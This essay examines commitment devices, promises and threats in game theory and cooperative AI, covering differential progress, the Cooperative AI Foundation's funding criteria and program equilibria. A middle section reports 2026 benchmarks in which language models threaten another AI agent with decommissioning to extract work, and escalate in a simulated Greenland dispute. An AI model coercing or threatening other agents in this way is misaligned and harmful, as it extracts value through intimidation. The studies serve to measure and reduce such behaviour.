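# Commitment Devices Without Threats: Differential Progress in Cooperative AI

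## Commitments, promises and threats

A commitment device is anything that binds an agent to a future action and lets others see that it is bound. Examples include a signed contract and an army burning its boats after landing. People use such devices because many agreements that would benefit everyone fail without them, as each side suspects that the other will take the benefits without doing its part. But an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can usually bind itself to carry out a threat too, so a device that helps two traders may also help a blackmailer.

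This double use matters in cooperative AI, a field that studies how people and AI systems can improve their joint welfare. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) list commitment among the basic capabilities that cooperation needs. When they discuss the downsides of their programme, they point out that coercion needs it too. They ask whether researchers can find capabilities that favour cooperation over coercion. Advancing those faster than capabilities that also serve harm is called differential progress.

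The stakes may be higher for AI systems than for people. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a future with many powerful AI systems and no authority above them. States are in a similar position today, and they arm against each other partly because nobody can enforce a peace. AI systems that could commit much more reliably than humans might avoid this problem, but they could also threaten each other more effectively. Leskelä expects that this could destroy a great deal of value by the standards of almost any set of goals.

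### Two standard games

A game, in the technical sense, has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that record how much each player values each outcome. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody. The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, to which Dafoe and colleagues give these payoffs (Row's first, then Column's):

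| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Column does, Row gains 0.5 by defecting, and Column is in the same position. So both defect and get 0, though both could have had 1. More information would not help, because the players already know everything about the game, and neither would talking. What would help is a conditional commitment, meaning one whose content depends on what others do or have committed to. Suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column's real options are now 1 and 0, and Column cooperates. (Programs that read each other's code are one way to build such a commitment.)

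In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Row goes straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If players do not randomise, the game has two equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other does not, and both drivers prefer to be the one who does not. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving for 0.5 and crashing for 0. This averts a crash and secures 1.5 for whoever does it first, but if both drivers do it at once, they collide.

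### How losing options can help

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, built an account of bargaining on moves like this one, arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An extra option, which one can ordinarily ignore without harm, can hurt in bargaining because the other side knows about it and will hold out until one uses it.

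In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then buying the house at $17,000 would cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. His claim that he won't pay more than $16,000 is now true, and the seller can accept that price or keep the house.

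Schelling acknowledged that the trick has weaknesses. It works only if the seller can see the bet. If buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. A penalty payable to someone is also firm only to the extent that the person is unwilling to renegotiate. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing.

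### Promises, threats and bare demands

Schelling's buyer makes what one might call a bare demand. He commits to his own terms, and a seller who refuses them loses only the sale.

A promise is a commitment to benefit someone if they do something. Schelling points out that the legal privileges of corporations include the "right" to be sued, which is useful because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. When people cannot make binding promises, both sides can lose badly. For example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would swear never to identify him, but neither can make the oath binding.

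A threat is a commitment to harm someone unless they comply with a demand, even though carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. That last condition is essential to the definition, because a country that says it will fight if attacked may only be reporting what it would want to do anyway, which requires no commitment device. Schelling was interested in threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, either before or after the event. The threatener commits to them anyway because, if the threat works, he never has to carry it out.

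This suggests a simple test for telling promises from threats. A commitment is a promise if it makes an agent act against its own interest after the other side has complied, and a threat if it does so after the other side has refused. Row's commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma is purely a promise. Row would defect against a defector anyway (0 beats −0.5), so it needs the device only when Column has cooperated and Row could get 1.5 by defecting instead of 1 by cooperating.

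The test is weak when the commitment is to withhold a benefit, as another of Schelling's examples shows. Two projects each cost 3 to whoever carries them out, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. A would never undertake one alone. B would undertake both, for a net gain of 2, and A would gain 4 without contributing. Suppose B commits to abandon both projects unless A carries out one of them. A gives in and ends up with 1, while B ends up with 5. A is 3 worse off than if B had made no commitment, and has given in to a threat that would have left B 2 worse off if carried out. But A is also 1 better off than if B did nothing for A, and by that comparison the commitment sounds like a fair trade.

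Schelling calls this a threat, and he treats the ending of foreign aid the same way. Someone who thinks nobody is entitled to aid will see only a donor attaching conditions to a gift. The law of duress faces a similar difficulty, since a threat to do something lawful can still be wrongful. Payoffs alone cannot settle what counts as a threat, because that also depends on a baseline of what each party could expect from the other. People disagree about baselines, so anyone who wants to build a device that forbids threats has to choose a baseline for it.

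### The ransom game

The baseline is clear in a small game between a threatener and a target. The threatener, say a criminal who has broken into a company's computers, demands a ransom of 4 from the target, which starts with 10. The target first pays or refuses, and the threatener then does harm or leaves. Harm lowers the target's payoff by 8 and the threatener's by 1.

| Target | Threatener | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
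|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Leaves | 0 | 10 |
| Pays | Leaves | 4 | 6 |
| Refuses | Harms | −1 | 2 |
| Pays | Harms | 3 | −2 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. After a refusal, the threatener gets 0 by leaving and −1 by doing harm. After a payment, it gets 4 by leaving and 3 by doing harm. It therefore leaves in both cases. The target can work this out, so it refuses and gets 10 instead of paying and getting 6. The outcome is (0, 10), whatever the threatener said beforehand.

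In another Nash equilibrium, the threatener plans to do harm if refused, and the target pays. Neither can gain by changing plans alone. The target would fall from 6 to 2 by refusing, and the threatener, having received its 4, never has to act on the plan. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that the threatener would not carry out when the time came. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), a seminar held for Nash's Nobel award, describes how Reinhard Selten ruled out such cases by requiring equilibrium in every part of the game that play might reach. Selten called this subgame perfection, and in the ransom game only (0, 10) meets this requirement.

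If the threatener has a commitment device, it can bind itself to "harm if refused". Refusing is then worth 2 to the target and paying is worth 6, so the target pays, and the outcome moves from (0, 10) to (4, 6). No harm occurs, and the threatener gains exactly what the target loses. The threatener doesn't need to promise to leave after payment, since it prefers to leave anyway. If it preferred to do harm after being paid, but still preferred to leave after a refusal, it would need a promise as well as a threat, a combination that Schelling also analyzes.

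The threat works only because the harm is conditional on the target refusing. If the threatener committed to doing harm regardless, the target would get 2 by refusing and −2 by complying, so it would refuse and leave the threatener with −1.

Real commitments are rarely certain, but a threat can work without certainty. If the target believes that the commitment will hold with probability *p*, refusing is worth 10 − 8*p*, so paying is better once *p* exceeds one half. If the target pays with probability *q*, the threatener earns 4*q* − (1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 1, by binding itself, which is positive once *q* exceeds one fifth. The threat is a good bet in this game because the threatener gains 4 when the target pays and loses only 1 when it refuses. A threatener facing many such targets would break even with four out of five refusing, while the targets' average payoff fell from 10 to 2.8.

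Schelling thought the target's best defence was to act before the threatener could commit. If the target has already committed to refusing, the threatener gains nothing by making a threat. If the threatener commits anyway, the result is (−1, 2), and nine of the original ten units are lost. Another of his defences is to make it impossible for the threatener to check whether the target has complied. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted, which also makes it harder for them to sell their votes. So a device that lets agents prove they have kept a promise may expose them to threats, even if the threatener never uses it.

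### Enforcement in Nash's bargaining model

Economists had treated promises and threats together before Schelling's essay appeared. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, studied two people who can discuss their situation and agree on a joint plan, and he assumed that someone would enforce their agreement. He then extended his earlier bargaining theory to cases involving threats.

The model has two stages, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it. Each player first commits to a threat. Then both state demands, and if the demands are compatible, each player gets what they asked for. If not, both must carry out their threats. An umpire enforces contracts and commitments. Nash saw that the threats needed an umpire, since "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". His proposed solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they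 would get without an agreement.

The ransom game illustrates this if the players can negotiate the size of the ransom. If the threatener plans to leave when talks break down, the payoffs from breakdown are (0, 10), the players gain nothing by agreeing, and the ransom is zero. If it plans to do harm instead, the payoffs from breakdown are (−1, 2). The players then gain a total of 9 by agreeing, the product of their gains is largest when each gains 4.5, and the ransom is 3.5. The size of the ransom depends on the harm the umpire would have ordered if talks had broken down, even though he never has to order it.

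At the Nobel seminar, John Harsanyi defined cooperative games as those in which players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and non-cooperative games as those in which they can do neither. His definition groups the two abilities together, while the hope behind differential progress is to make enforceable agreements possible without also enabling irrevocable threats.

Later economists loosened some of Nash's assumptions. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, observed that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary and extended the model so that players choose whether to commit. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, studied players who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off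 setting. This is some reason to doubt that threats would disappear if umpires declined to enforce them.

### Kinds of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitment devices in two ways. A device is unilateral if one agent can put the commitment into effect alone, and multilateral if several agents have to consent. The commitment can be unconditional, or conditional on events or on what others do. They also note that some devices are soft, penalizing an agent for breaking its commitment, while others remove the option of breaking it.

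Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make. A large firm makes one when it adopts a technical standard, as does anyone who takes a step that is hard to reverse. Unilateral conditional commitments are harder to construct, probably because the agent must bind itself to more complicated behaviour, but they can achieve more. The standard multilateral device is a legal contract. These categories can overlap. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating American state commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same commitment. Dafoe and colleagues regard a set of such commitments as equivalent to a single multilateral one.

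Row's "cooperate if and only if you cooperate" and the threatener's "harm if refused" are both unilateral, conditional commitments, and a device general enough to express the first can often express the second. Dafoe and colleagues raise the possibility that multilateral devices favour cooperation, and a target would indeed be unlikely to sign a contract that binds someone to harm it.

### What "without threats" could mean

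A designer who wants to provide commitment without threats might have one of several aims. The strictest is a device that cannot express threats at all. The threatener in the ransom game would then be unable to bind itself to "harm if refused", and the outcome would return to (0, 10) unless the threatener found another device.

A weaker aim is to make threats unprofitable, so that the threatener can still bind itself but expects to gain nothing by doing so. With these payoffs, that requires the target to give in no more than one time in five. This protects the target only to the extent that threateners judge the odds correctly. If a threatener overestimates the chance that the target will give in, binds itself and is refused, it will carry out the harm and the target will lose 8.

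The weakest aim is to make carried-out threats harmless. A threat may still work, and the target may still hand over 4, but if the target refuses and the threat is carried out, it no longer drops from 10 to 2 in anything it really cares about. How much this helps depends on how often threateners carry out their threats and on whether the protection leads to more threats.

Abolishing commitment altogether would meet the strictest of these aims, but it would leave both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff of 0. A useful device has to address the move to (4, 6) in the ransom game, or the harm behind it, while still letting Row and Column reach (1, 1) in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

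## What the Cooperative AI Foundation counts as differential progress

Differential progress grew out of a 2002 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about technology in general. Writing about existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential), he suggested speeding up technologies that reduce such risks and delaying those that increase them. He called this differential technological development, and offered it as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole. Funders can influence whether a technology is developed, when, by whom and in what context. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), included in the online introduction *Differential technological development*, Bostrom argues that all of these matter.

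The idea circulated for years within a small community. *Differential technology development* was, its researchers believed, the first academic article to set out the principle in full. The term "differential progress" is broader. *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines it as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it.

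This criterion is easiest to apply when the helpful and harmful technologies are separate. Air filters, for example, protect people from a virus but don't help anyone make one. Commitment devices are harder to classify, because Row in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the threatener in the ransom game may use the same one.

### The foundation's criterion

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on making advanced AI systems better at cooperating. It began with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. Its trustees include Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who both worked on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

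In its mission text, the foundation acknowledges that cooperative AI research can backfire. Systems that understand other agents better can cooperate with them more easily, but can also deceive and manipulate them, and the ability to commit is similarly dual-use. The foundation therefore wants to support research that makes significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones. It defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. Dual-use capabilities are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering other agents, so they may not improve welfare robustly.

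A project that advances both kinds of capability can meet this criterion as long as it advances the cooperative kind more. The foundation doesn't specify how much more.

The same reasoning appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, an online seminar that Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin gave in March 2022. Both had ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that also uses the term "differential progress", and Clifton is now a trustee of the foundation. They argued that the foundation should focus on skills that robustly improve social welfare rather than those that are "dangerously dual-use". They also pointed out that judging whether research makes differential progress requires a rigorous definition and a way to measure it, and they presented early work towards both. The foundation's mission text likewise leaves a full definition of cooperative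 skills to further research.

### Why commitment is dual-use

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from another through threats or force, and give several reasons not to want people or machines to become better at it. Coercion can transfer value to whoever is more skilled at it, whether or not they deserve it. It exposes society to threats and the use of force, and becoming better at coercion may lead to more of it. Unlike cooperation, it isn't guaranteed to benefit even the parties involved.

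They find the same double use in most of the capabilities they study. Knowing what another agent wants helps in finding a deal, but also in finding that agent's weak points. Learning to send messages that others believe also helps an agent lie. But they suggest that some skills may favour cooperation, mainly cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. An agent can ignore a cheap-talk channel if listening doesn't benefit it. The target in the ransom game can't protect itself from a commitment this way. Once the threatener has visibly bound itself, a target that ignores this and refuses gets 2 instead of 10.

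Cooperation also depends on coercion in some cases. Parties to a contract make their promises credible by agreeing to be punished if they break them, and most people want the state to be able to use force. So a funder who avoided every capability for making others worse off would also have to avoid contracts.

Dafoe and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic. They hypothesize that large, broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence tend to improve overall welfare. Part of their argument is that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. They also argue that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chances against each other. They concede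 that this applies most to coercion that only moves wealth around, but they think deterrence often makes destructive capabilities cancel out too, and they cite nuclear weapons as an example.

The ransom game gives this argument limited support, because the target can cancel the threatener's advantage only by committing first. If both commit at the same time, the threatener carries out the threat, so coercive abilities that cancel out on average can still do great harm when both sides use them at once.

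### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's page of guidance for grant applicants, distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). The foundation notes that many capabilities are dual-use and says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. It also invites research on how far differential development is possible at all.

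The distinction suggests two ways to get commitment without threats. A designer can restrict the capability, for example with a device that can express Row's promise but not "harm if refused". Or a developer can leave the capability general and train systems to be disinclined to make threats, even though they could commit to carrying them out.

Restricting the capability to commit may also remove useful commitments, because Row's promise and the threatener's threat have the same logical form. Training away the propensity to make threats protects others only from the agents a company trains itself. A criminal will choose or train an agent that does make threats and use the same device, so this approach is more promising against harm that developers don't intend than against deliberate misuse.

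The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded work on both capabilities and propensities. It reports that Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor for a 2025–2026 project on the coercive capabilities of AI systems. The project aims to find practical ways to measure them and to model the risks at different levels of capability. Its stated rationale is the dual-use problem. On propensities, Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 to study how AI agents acquire unintended goals that concern other agents, such as spite. The purpose is to learn how to design training that selects for cooperative dispositions.

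### Which environments count

The criterion requires that a capability raise welfare "in a wide range of environments", so whether a capability meets it depends heavily on which environments a funder includes. The table below applies the criterion to a general commitment device in the three games defined earlier. Welfare is the sum of the payoffs, which assumes that one player's units are worth the same as another's. For Chicken without commitment, the table uses the equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time.

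| Game | Who commits | Total without the device | Total with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Row | 0 | 2 |
| Chicken | One driver | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chicken | Both drivers at once | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ransom game, target pays | Threatener | 10 | 10 |
| Ransom game, target refuses | Threatener | 10 | 1 |

A commitment device creates value in the Prisoner's Dilemma but destroys it when the target of a threat refuses to comply. In Chicken it can do either, depending on how many drivers have it, which poses a problem for the hypothesis that broadly distributed abilities are safer.

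The overall verdict therefore depends on the mix of situations. If targets pay nine times in ten, a ransom game loses 0.9 on average, and the gain of 2 from a single Prisoner's Dilemma makes up for two such games. If targets pay only half the time, the average loss is 4.5, and it takes more than two Prisoner's Dilemmas to make up for one ransom game. Nobody knows what mix AI agents will face, or how often they will give in. The mix may also change after the device is introduced, because criminals will look for targets once ransoms become profitable.

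Almost no capability would raise welfare in every environment, so a funder has to exclude some environments as unlikely or unimportant. Whether a device that can express threats counts as differential progress may depend on which environments the funder excludes.

### Whose welfare counts

The table also shows a problem with adding up payoffs. The total stays at 10 when the target pays, so a successful threat doesn't count as a loss. By this measure, training targets always to pay would be one way to make the device safer. Giving more weight to whoever is worst off makes the problem worse, because the lowest payoff in the game rises from 0 to 4 when the threatener gets its ransom.

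A stricter standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and someone better off. Dafoe and colleagues lean towards it, since the cooperation they hope to favour over coercion is Pareto-improving. The move from (0, 10) to (4, 6) fails because the target loses 4, while Row's promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes. The standard gives clear answers about threats, but it is too strict elsewhere because it rules out many changes that most people would welcome, such as the arrival of a competitor that lowers prices and reduces an established firm's profit.

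People outside the game matter as well. If Row and Column are two shops and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, the device that takes them from (0, 0) to (1, 1) helps them fix prices at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues discuss this danger, citing technologies that help criminals trade with each other, bidders who collude in auctions, and recent research suggesting that pricing algorithms may collude without communicating explicitly. Greater cohesion within one country can also endanger its rivals. A capability that is useful only for making agreements can therefore fail the foundation's criterion even if no one makes a threat.

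The Cooperative AI Foundation says its fundamental concern is the benefit of all, and it acknowledges that advances in cooperative AI may not be good for everyone. It says that different perspectives and values must be taken into account, but it offers no rule for weighing gains to some against losses to others. The lack of a rule may not matter much for most grants, but it matters for commitment devices, because a ransom that the target pays can count as neutral, good or bad under different reasonable rules.

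### What others would build anyway

Another objection to the whole programme is that funding cooperation research could speed up dangerous capabilities. One reply from within the field is that people outside it are developing these capabilities anyway. On this view, the field's job is to study them as they emerge and steer their development, more than to advance them.

This reply is plausible for commitment, because businesses already want agents that can sign contracts and make payments. But it reduces the benefits that can be credited to the research as well as the harms. If a general commitment device is coming anyway, Row and Column will reach (1, 1) without the foundation's help, and a funder can't take credit for that while disclaiming responsibility for the ransoms. The foundation itself asks whether work is "likely to be done anyway", and it gives priority to improvements over the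 next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support.

The reply also changes which research looks most valuable. A device that can't express threats doesn't protect the target if the threatener can get a general one elsewhere. The restricted device helps only if people adopt it instead of the general one, perhaps because it arrived first, as Bostrom's emphasis on the order in which technologies arrive would suggest, or because others refuse to deal with anyone who uses anything else. If the general device is already in wide use, methods that make threats unprofitable or harmless become more valuable, since they don't depend on controlling which devices the threatener can get.

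### The 2026 funding call

In June 2026 the foundation put the criterion into practice in its largest funding opportunity so far. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $300,000 or up to $1 million per project for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents built and deployed by different organisations. ARIA is a British government funding agency, and Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic one. The call covers realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight of agents already in use.

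The foundation mentions neither differential progress nor dual use in the announcement. It does apply something like its neglectedness test, since it expects market forces to solve some of the problems and wants to fund research on the others. Much of the call would also count as differential progress in Bostrom's sense, because monitoring agents and limiting the harm they do collectively are ways to reduce risk.

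The infrastructure area is less clear-cut. It covers stress-testing the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that make interactions between agents secure. A protocol that survives these tests is more reliable for everyone who uses it. Suppose this research raises the chance that a commitment holds from 0.4 to 0.9. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's expected payoff from cooperating with Row, which has bound itself to cooperate in return, rises from 0.1 to 0.85. In the ransom game, the largest ransom the target would pay rather than risk refusing rises from 3.2 to 7.2. So making commitments more reliable doesn't by itself favour promises over threats. Stress tests could still favour promises if researchers looked for ways to abuse a protocol for coercion as well as ways to break it.

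### Measuring coercion by language models

The measurement Clifton and Martin demand has become easier since 2022, because researchers can now put language models in conflict scenarios thousands of times and count what the models do. Two 2026 projects measure how readily models turn to coercion.

*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduced Manager Coercion Bench, a test of whether models coerce other AI agents without being told to. The model under test works at an analytics company and needs a simple piece of work, such as tidying a data file, from another AI agent called Atlas. Only Atlas can do the work, and it will be decommissioned if it fails to. Atlas always declines politely. The model can then write to Atlas again, report that the task is complete, or report that it has failed. Each new message to Atlas is rated on a nine-step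 scale of pressure, on which the first step is the original request and the top two are threats to Atlas's standing or existence. A conversation's score is the highest step the model reaches.

The team tested six models on ten office tasks, three times each, for a total of 30 conversations per model in each version of the test. In the standard version, the model was Atlas's peer and rated its own messages. The four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Anthropic's two models generally went no further than rephrasing the request, and made one such threat in 60 conversations, during a later repetition of the test.

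Changes to the set-up had large effects. When the researchers hid the ladder and had another model score the messages, the four non-Anthropic models made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations as Atlas's peer and in 166 of 240 as its manager. Giving Atlas a genuine scheduling conflict as its reason for declining seemed to restrain the OpenAI and xAI models somewhat, but not the other two. Replacing Atlas with a copy of the model under test did not make the Google and xAI models gentler. Explicitly telling the models not to coerce eliminated existential threats in every model. These results suggest that developers and users can quite easily increase or decrease the propensity that the benchmark measures.

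Brazilek and colleagues designed their scenario to bring out coercion, so the rates don't measure how often models threaten each other in ordinary use. They also used only one fictional company and one personality for Atlas. DeepSeek's model, the only one whose reasoning they could read in full, identified the scenario as a test in 10 of 30 conversations, and it tended to make threats in those conversations too. They have since tested newer models and put the results on a public leaderboard.

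It is also unclear which messages count as threats. Ozerov, a reader who commented on the study, pointed out that some messages at the top of the ladder could be helpful warnings. A model that tells Atlas it will be decommissioned unless it does the work may be describing what will happen in the scenario, without committing to do any harm itself. Ozerov suggested giving the model a tool for deleting Atlas, which would show whether the model carries out its threats and whether it tells later copies of Atlas that it did.

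The second project, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland, with roles for the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions. Four count as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threatening to leave an alliance. The others include making an offer, appealing to an institution and conceding.

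Their simplest theoretical model of the dispute predicts that the United States applies pressure and Denmark gives in. The language models were much milder, cooperating in 87% of baseline choices in the English-language games. Framing matters here, as it does with Atlas. When the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility, the escalation rate in those games rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. Every model escalated more often, with the smallest increase in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the largest in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the rate was 10.9%.

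These figures need some caution. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of the archive's 3,615 games as mock runs, in which stand-in software replaced the language models, and another 270 as uncertain. They classify none of the Danish or Chinese games as real and base their main conclusions on the 2,572 English games, but 317 of those are mock runs too. The results on peaceful outcomes are much weaker, because 49 of the 58 games in which the United States won concessions without coercion were in Danish or Chinese.

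Escalation also differs from coercion. If Denmark responds to American pressure by strengthening its defences, the simulation counts both the pressure and the response as escalation. A funder who wanted to reduce threats would want to discourage the pressure but might well want to encourage the stronger defences.

Both projects are about propensities. On capabilities, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026), a study from the foundation co-written by Hatz, measured smaller effects from coercion than from deception. It lists as forthcoming a related study by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*. That distinction bears on the problem of baselines, since an agent can't refuse threats and accept fair offers unless it can tell them apart.

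### Would a new device increase coercion?

None of this research shows whether a new commitment device would make coercion more common, which is what a funder of such devices most needs to know. The models in Manager Coercion Bench could write threatening messages, and the players in the Greenland simulation could posture and apply pressure, but neither group had a way to commit to a future action.

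Agents' behavior without a commitment device may poorly predict their behavior with one. In the ransom game, a rational threatener that can't commit leaves the target alone because its threat would be empty. An agent that reasons this way would get a perfect score on a test of unprompted threats, but might start making them once it could bind itself. Conversely, a model that freely writes non-binding threats might hesitate to sign a commitment to do real damage.

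A more direct test would have the same agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ransom game, with and without the device. Researchers could compare the increase in mutual cooperation with the increase in ransom demands, payments and harm from carried-out threats. Repeating the test with a restricted device would show how much the restriction reduces both cooperation and coercion. The result would also depend on how often targets give in. Some researchers have begun to test responses to threats, for example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026).

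Even a good experiment of this kind would measure only the first reaction to a device. Over time, threateners would learn which targets give in, and targets would change their policies in response. People who want to extort money would also choose the models and instructions that suit them. If adding "do not coerce" to a prompt stops existential threats in a test, a criminal can presumably add an instruction to coerce.

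## Program games: agents that read each other's code

A computer program is about the most flexible commitment device that game theorists have studied. In a program game, each player submits a program, the programs read each other's code, and each program then chooses an action for its player. Players can't intervene after submitting, so they are bound to whatever their programs do. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it the form that most later work uses.

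### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he proposes a program that amounts to "if the other player's program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect".

Suppose Row and Column both submit it. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match and cooperates, so both players get 1. If Column submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so Row's program defects even if the new program cooperates. Column then gets 0 if its program defects and −0.5 if it cooperates, both worse than 1. Row is in the same position, so neither player can gain if only they change programs. Tennenholtz calls such a combination a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

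Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. If Row submits a program that always defects, Column can do no better than defect as well.

Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, because it will defect against a program that differs from it by a single space. Researchers have found two main ways around this. One is to have the program search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which cooperates only if it finds such a proof within a set length. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot will cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues have now formalized this theory in Lean, a language in which a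 computer checks every step of a proof.

The other way is to simulate the opponent. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its choice. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

These improvements make cooperation more robust, but a threatener could also use them. A program that does harm unless it can prove the target will comply would recognise a compliant target no matter how the target's code is written.

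### The folk theorems

Tennenholtz's second result covers games in general. It relies on the idea of a player's guarantee, which is the lowest payoff that the others can hold the player down to when the player responds as well as possible. For player *i*, this is

*v*ᵢ = min max *u*ᵢ,

where the others choose their strategies to minimise *i*'s payoff *u*ᵢ, and *i* then chooses a strategy to maximise it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's guarantee is 0.

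To reach a particular outcome, the players can all submit the same program, which lists each player's part in that outcome and a set of punishments. If all the programs match, each plays its part. If one player's program differs, the others play whatever holds that player down to its guarantee. A player therefore can't gain by deviating from an outcome that gives it at least its guarantee, so every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its guarantee is a program equilibrium. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. The best-known ones concern repeated games, in which players punish a deviation in later rounds, but programs make punishment possible in a game played only once.

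In Tennenholtz's version, the players' programs randomise independently, so they can't achieve some outcomes. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) removes this restriction for two-player games. In one of its examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average, but if they randomise separately, they can't both average more than 3.125. The paper solves this with a lottery that the two commitment devices run jointly, so that neither player can rig it.

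Kalai and colleagues also had to deal with circular commitments. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. They avoided this by having each device respond to the other device itself, rather than to the other device's resulting action. In the shops' case, each advertisement would have to name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might post.

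Using a device is voluntary in their model. A player can decline to commit and play the original game, and the theorem still holds.

### Peace and extortion in the ransom game

In the ransom game, the threatener can guarantee itself 0 by leaving, and the target can guarantee itself 2 by refusing. Both the peaceful outcome (0, 10) and the extortionate outcome (4, 6) meet these guarantees, so programs can sustain either. These pairs of programs would do it:

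| Outcome | Threatener's program | Target's program |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | Always leave | Always refuse |
| (4, 6) | Do harm if and only if the target refuses | Pay if and only if the threatener's program would punish a refusal |

With the first pair, the target already gets its best possible payoff, and the threatener can't get more than 0 from a target that always refuses. With the second, the threatener gets its best possible payoff, and refusing would reduce the target's payoff from 6 to 2. Subgame perfection no longer rules out (4, 6), since the program will carry out the threat regardless.

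The theorems permit even worse outcomes for the target. Suppose the target pays and the threatener still does harm half the time. The payoffs then average (3.5, 2), which just meets the target's guarantee. Programs can also sustain this outcome if the threatener's program always punishes a refusal and the target's program refuses to pay any threatener that submits a different program.

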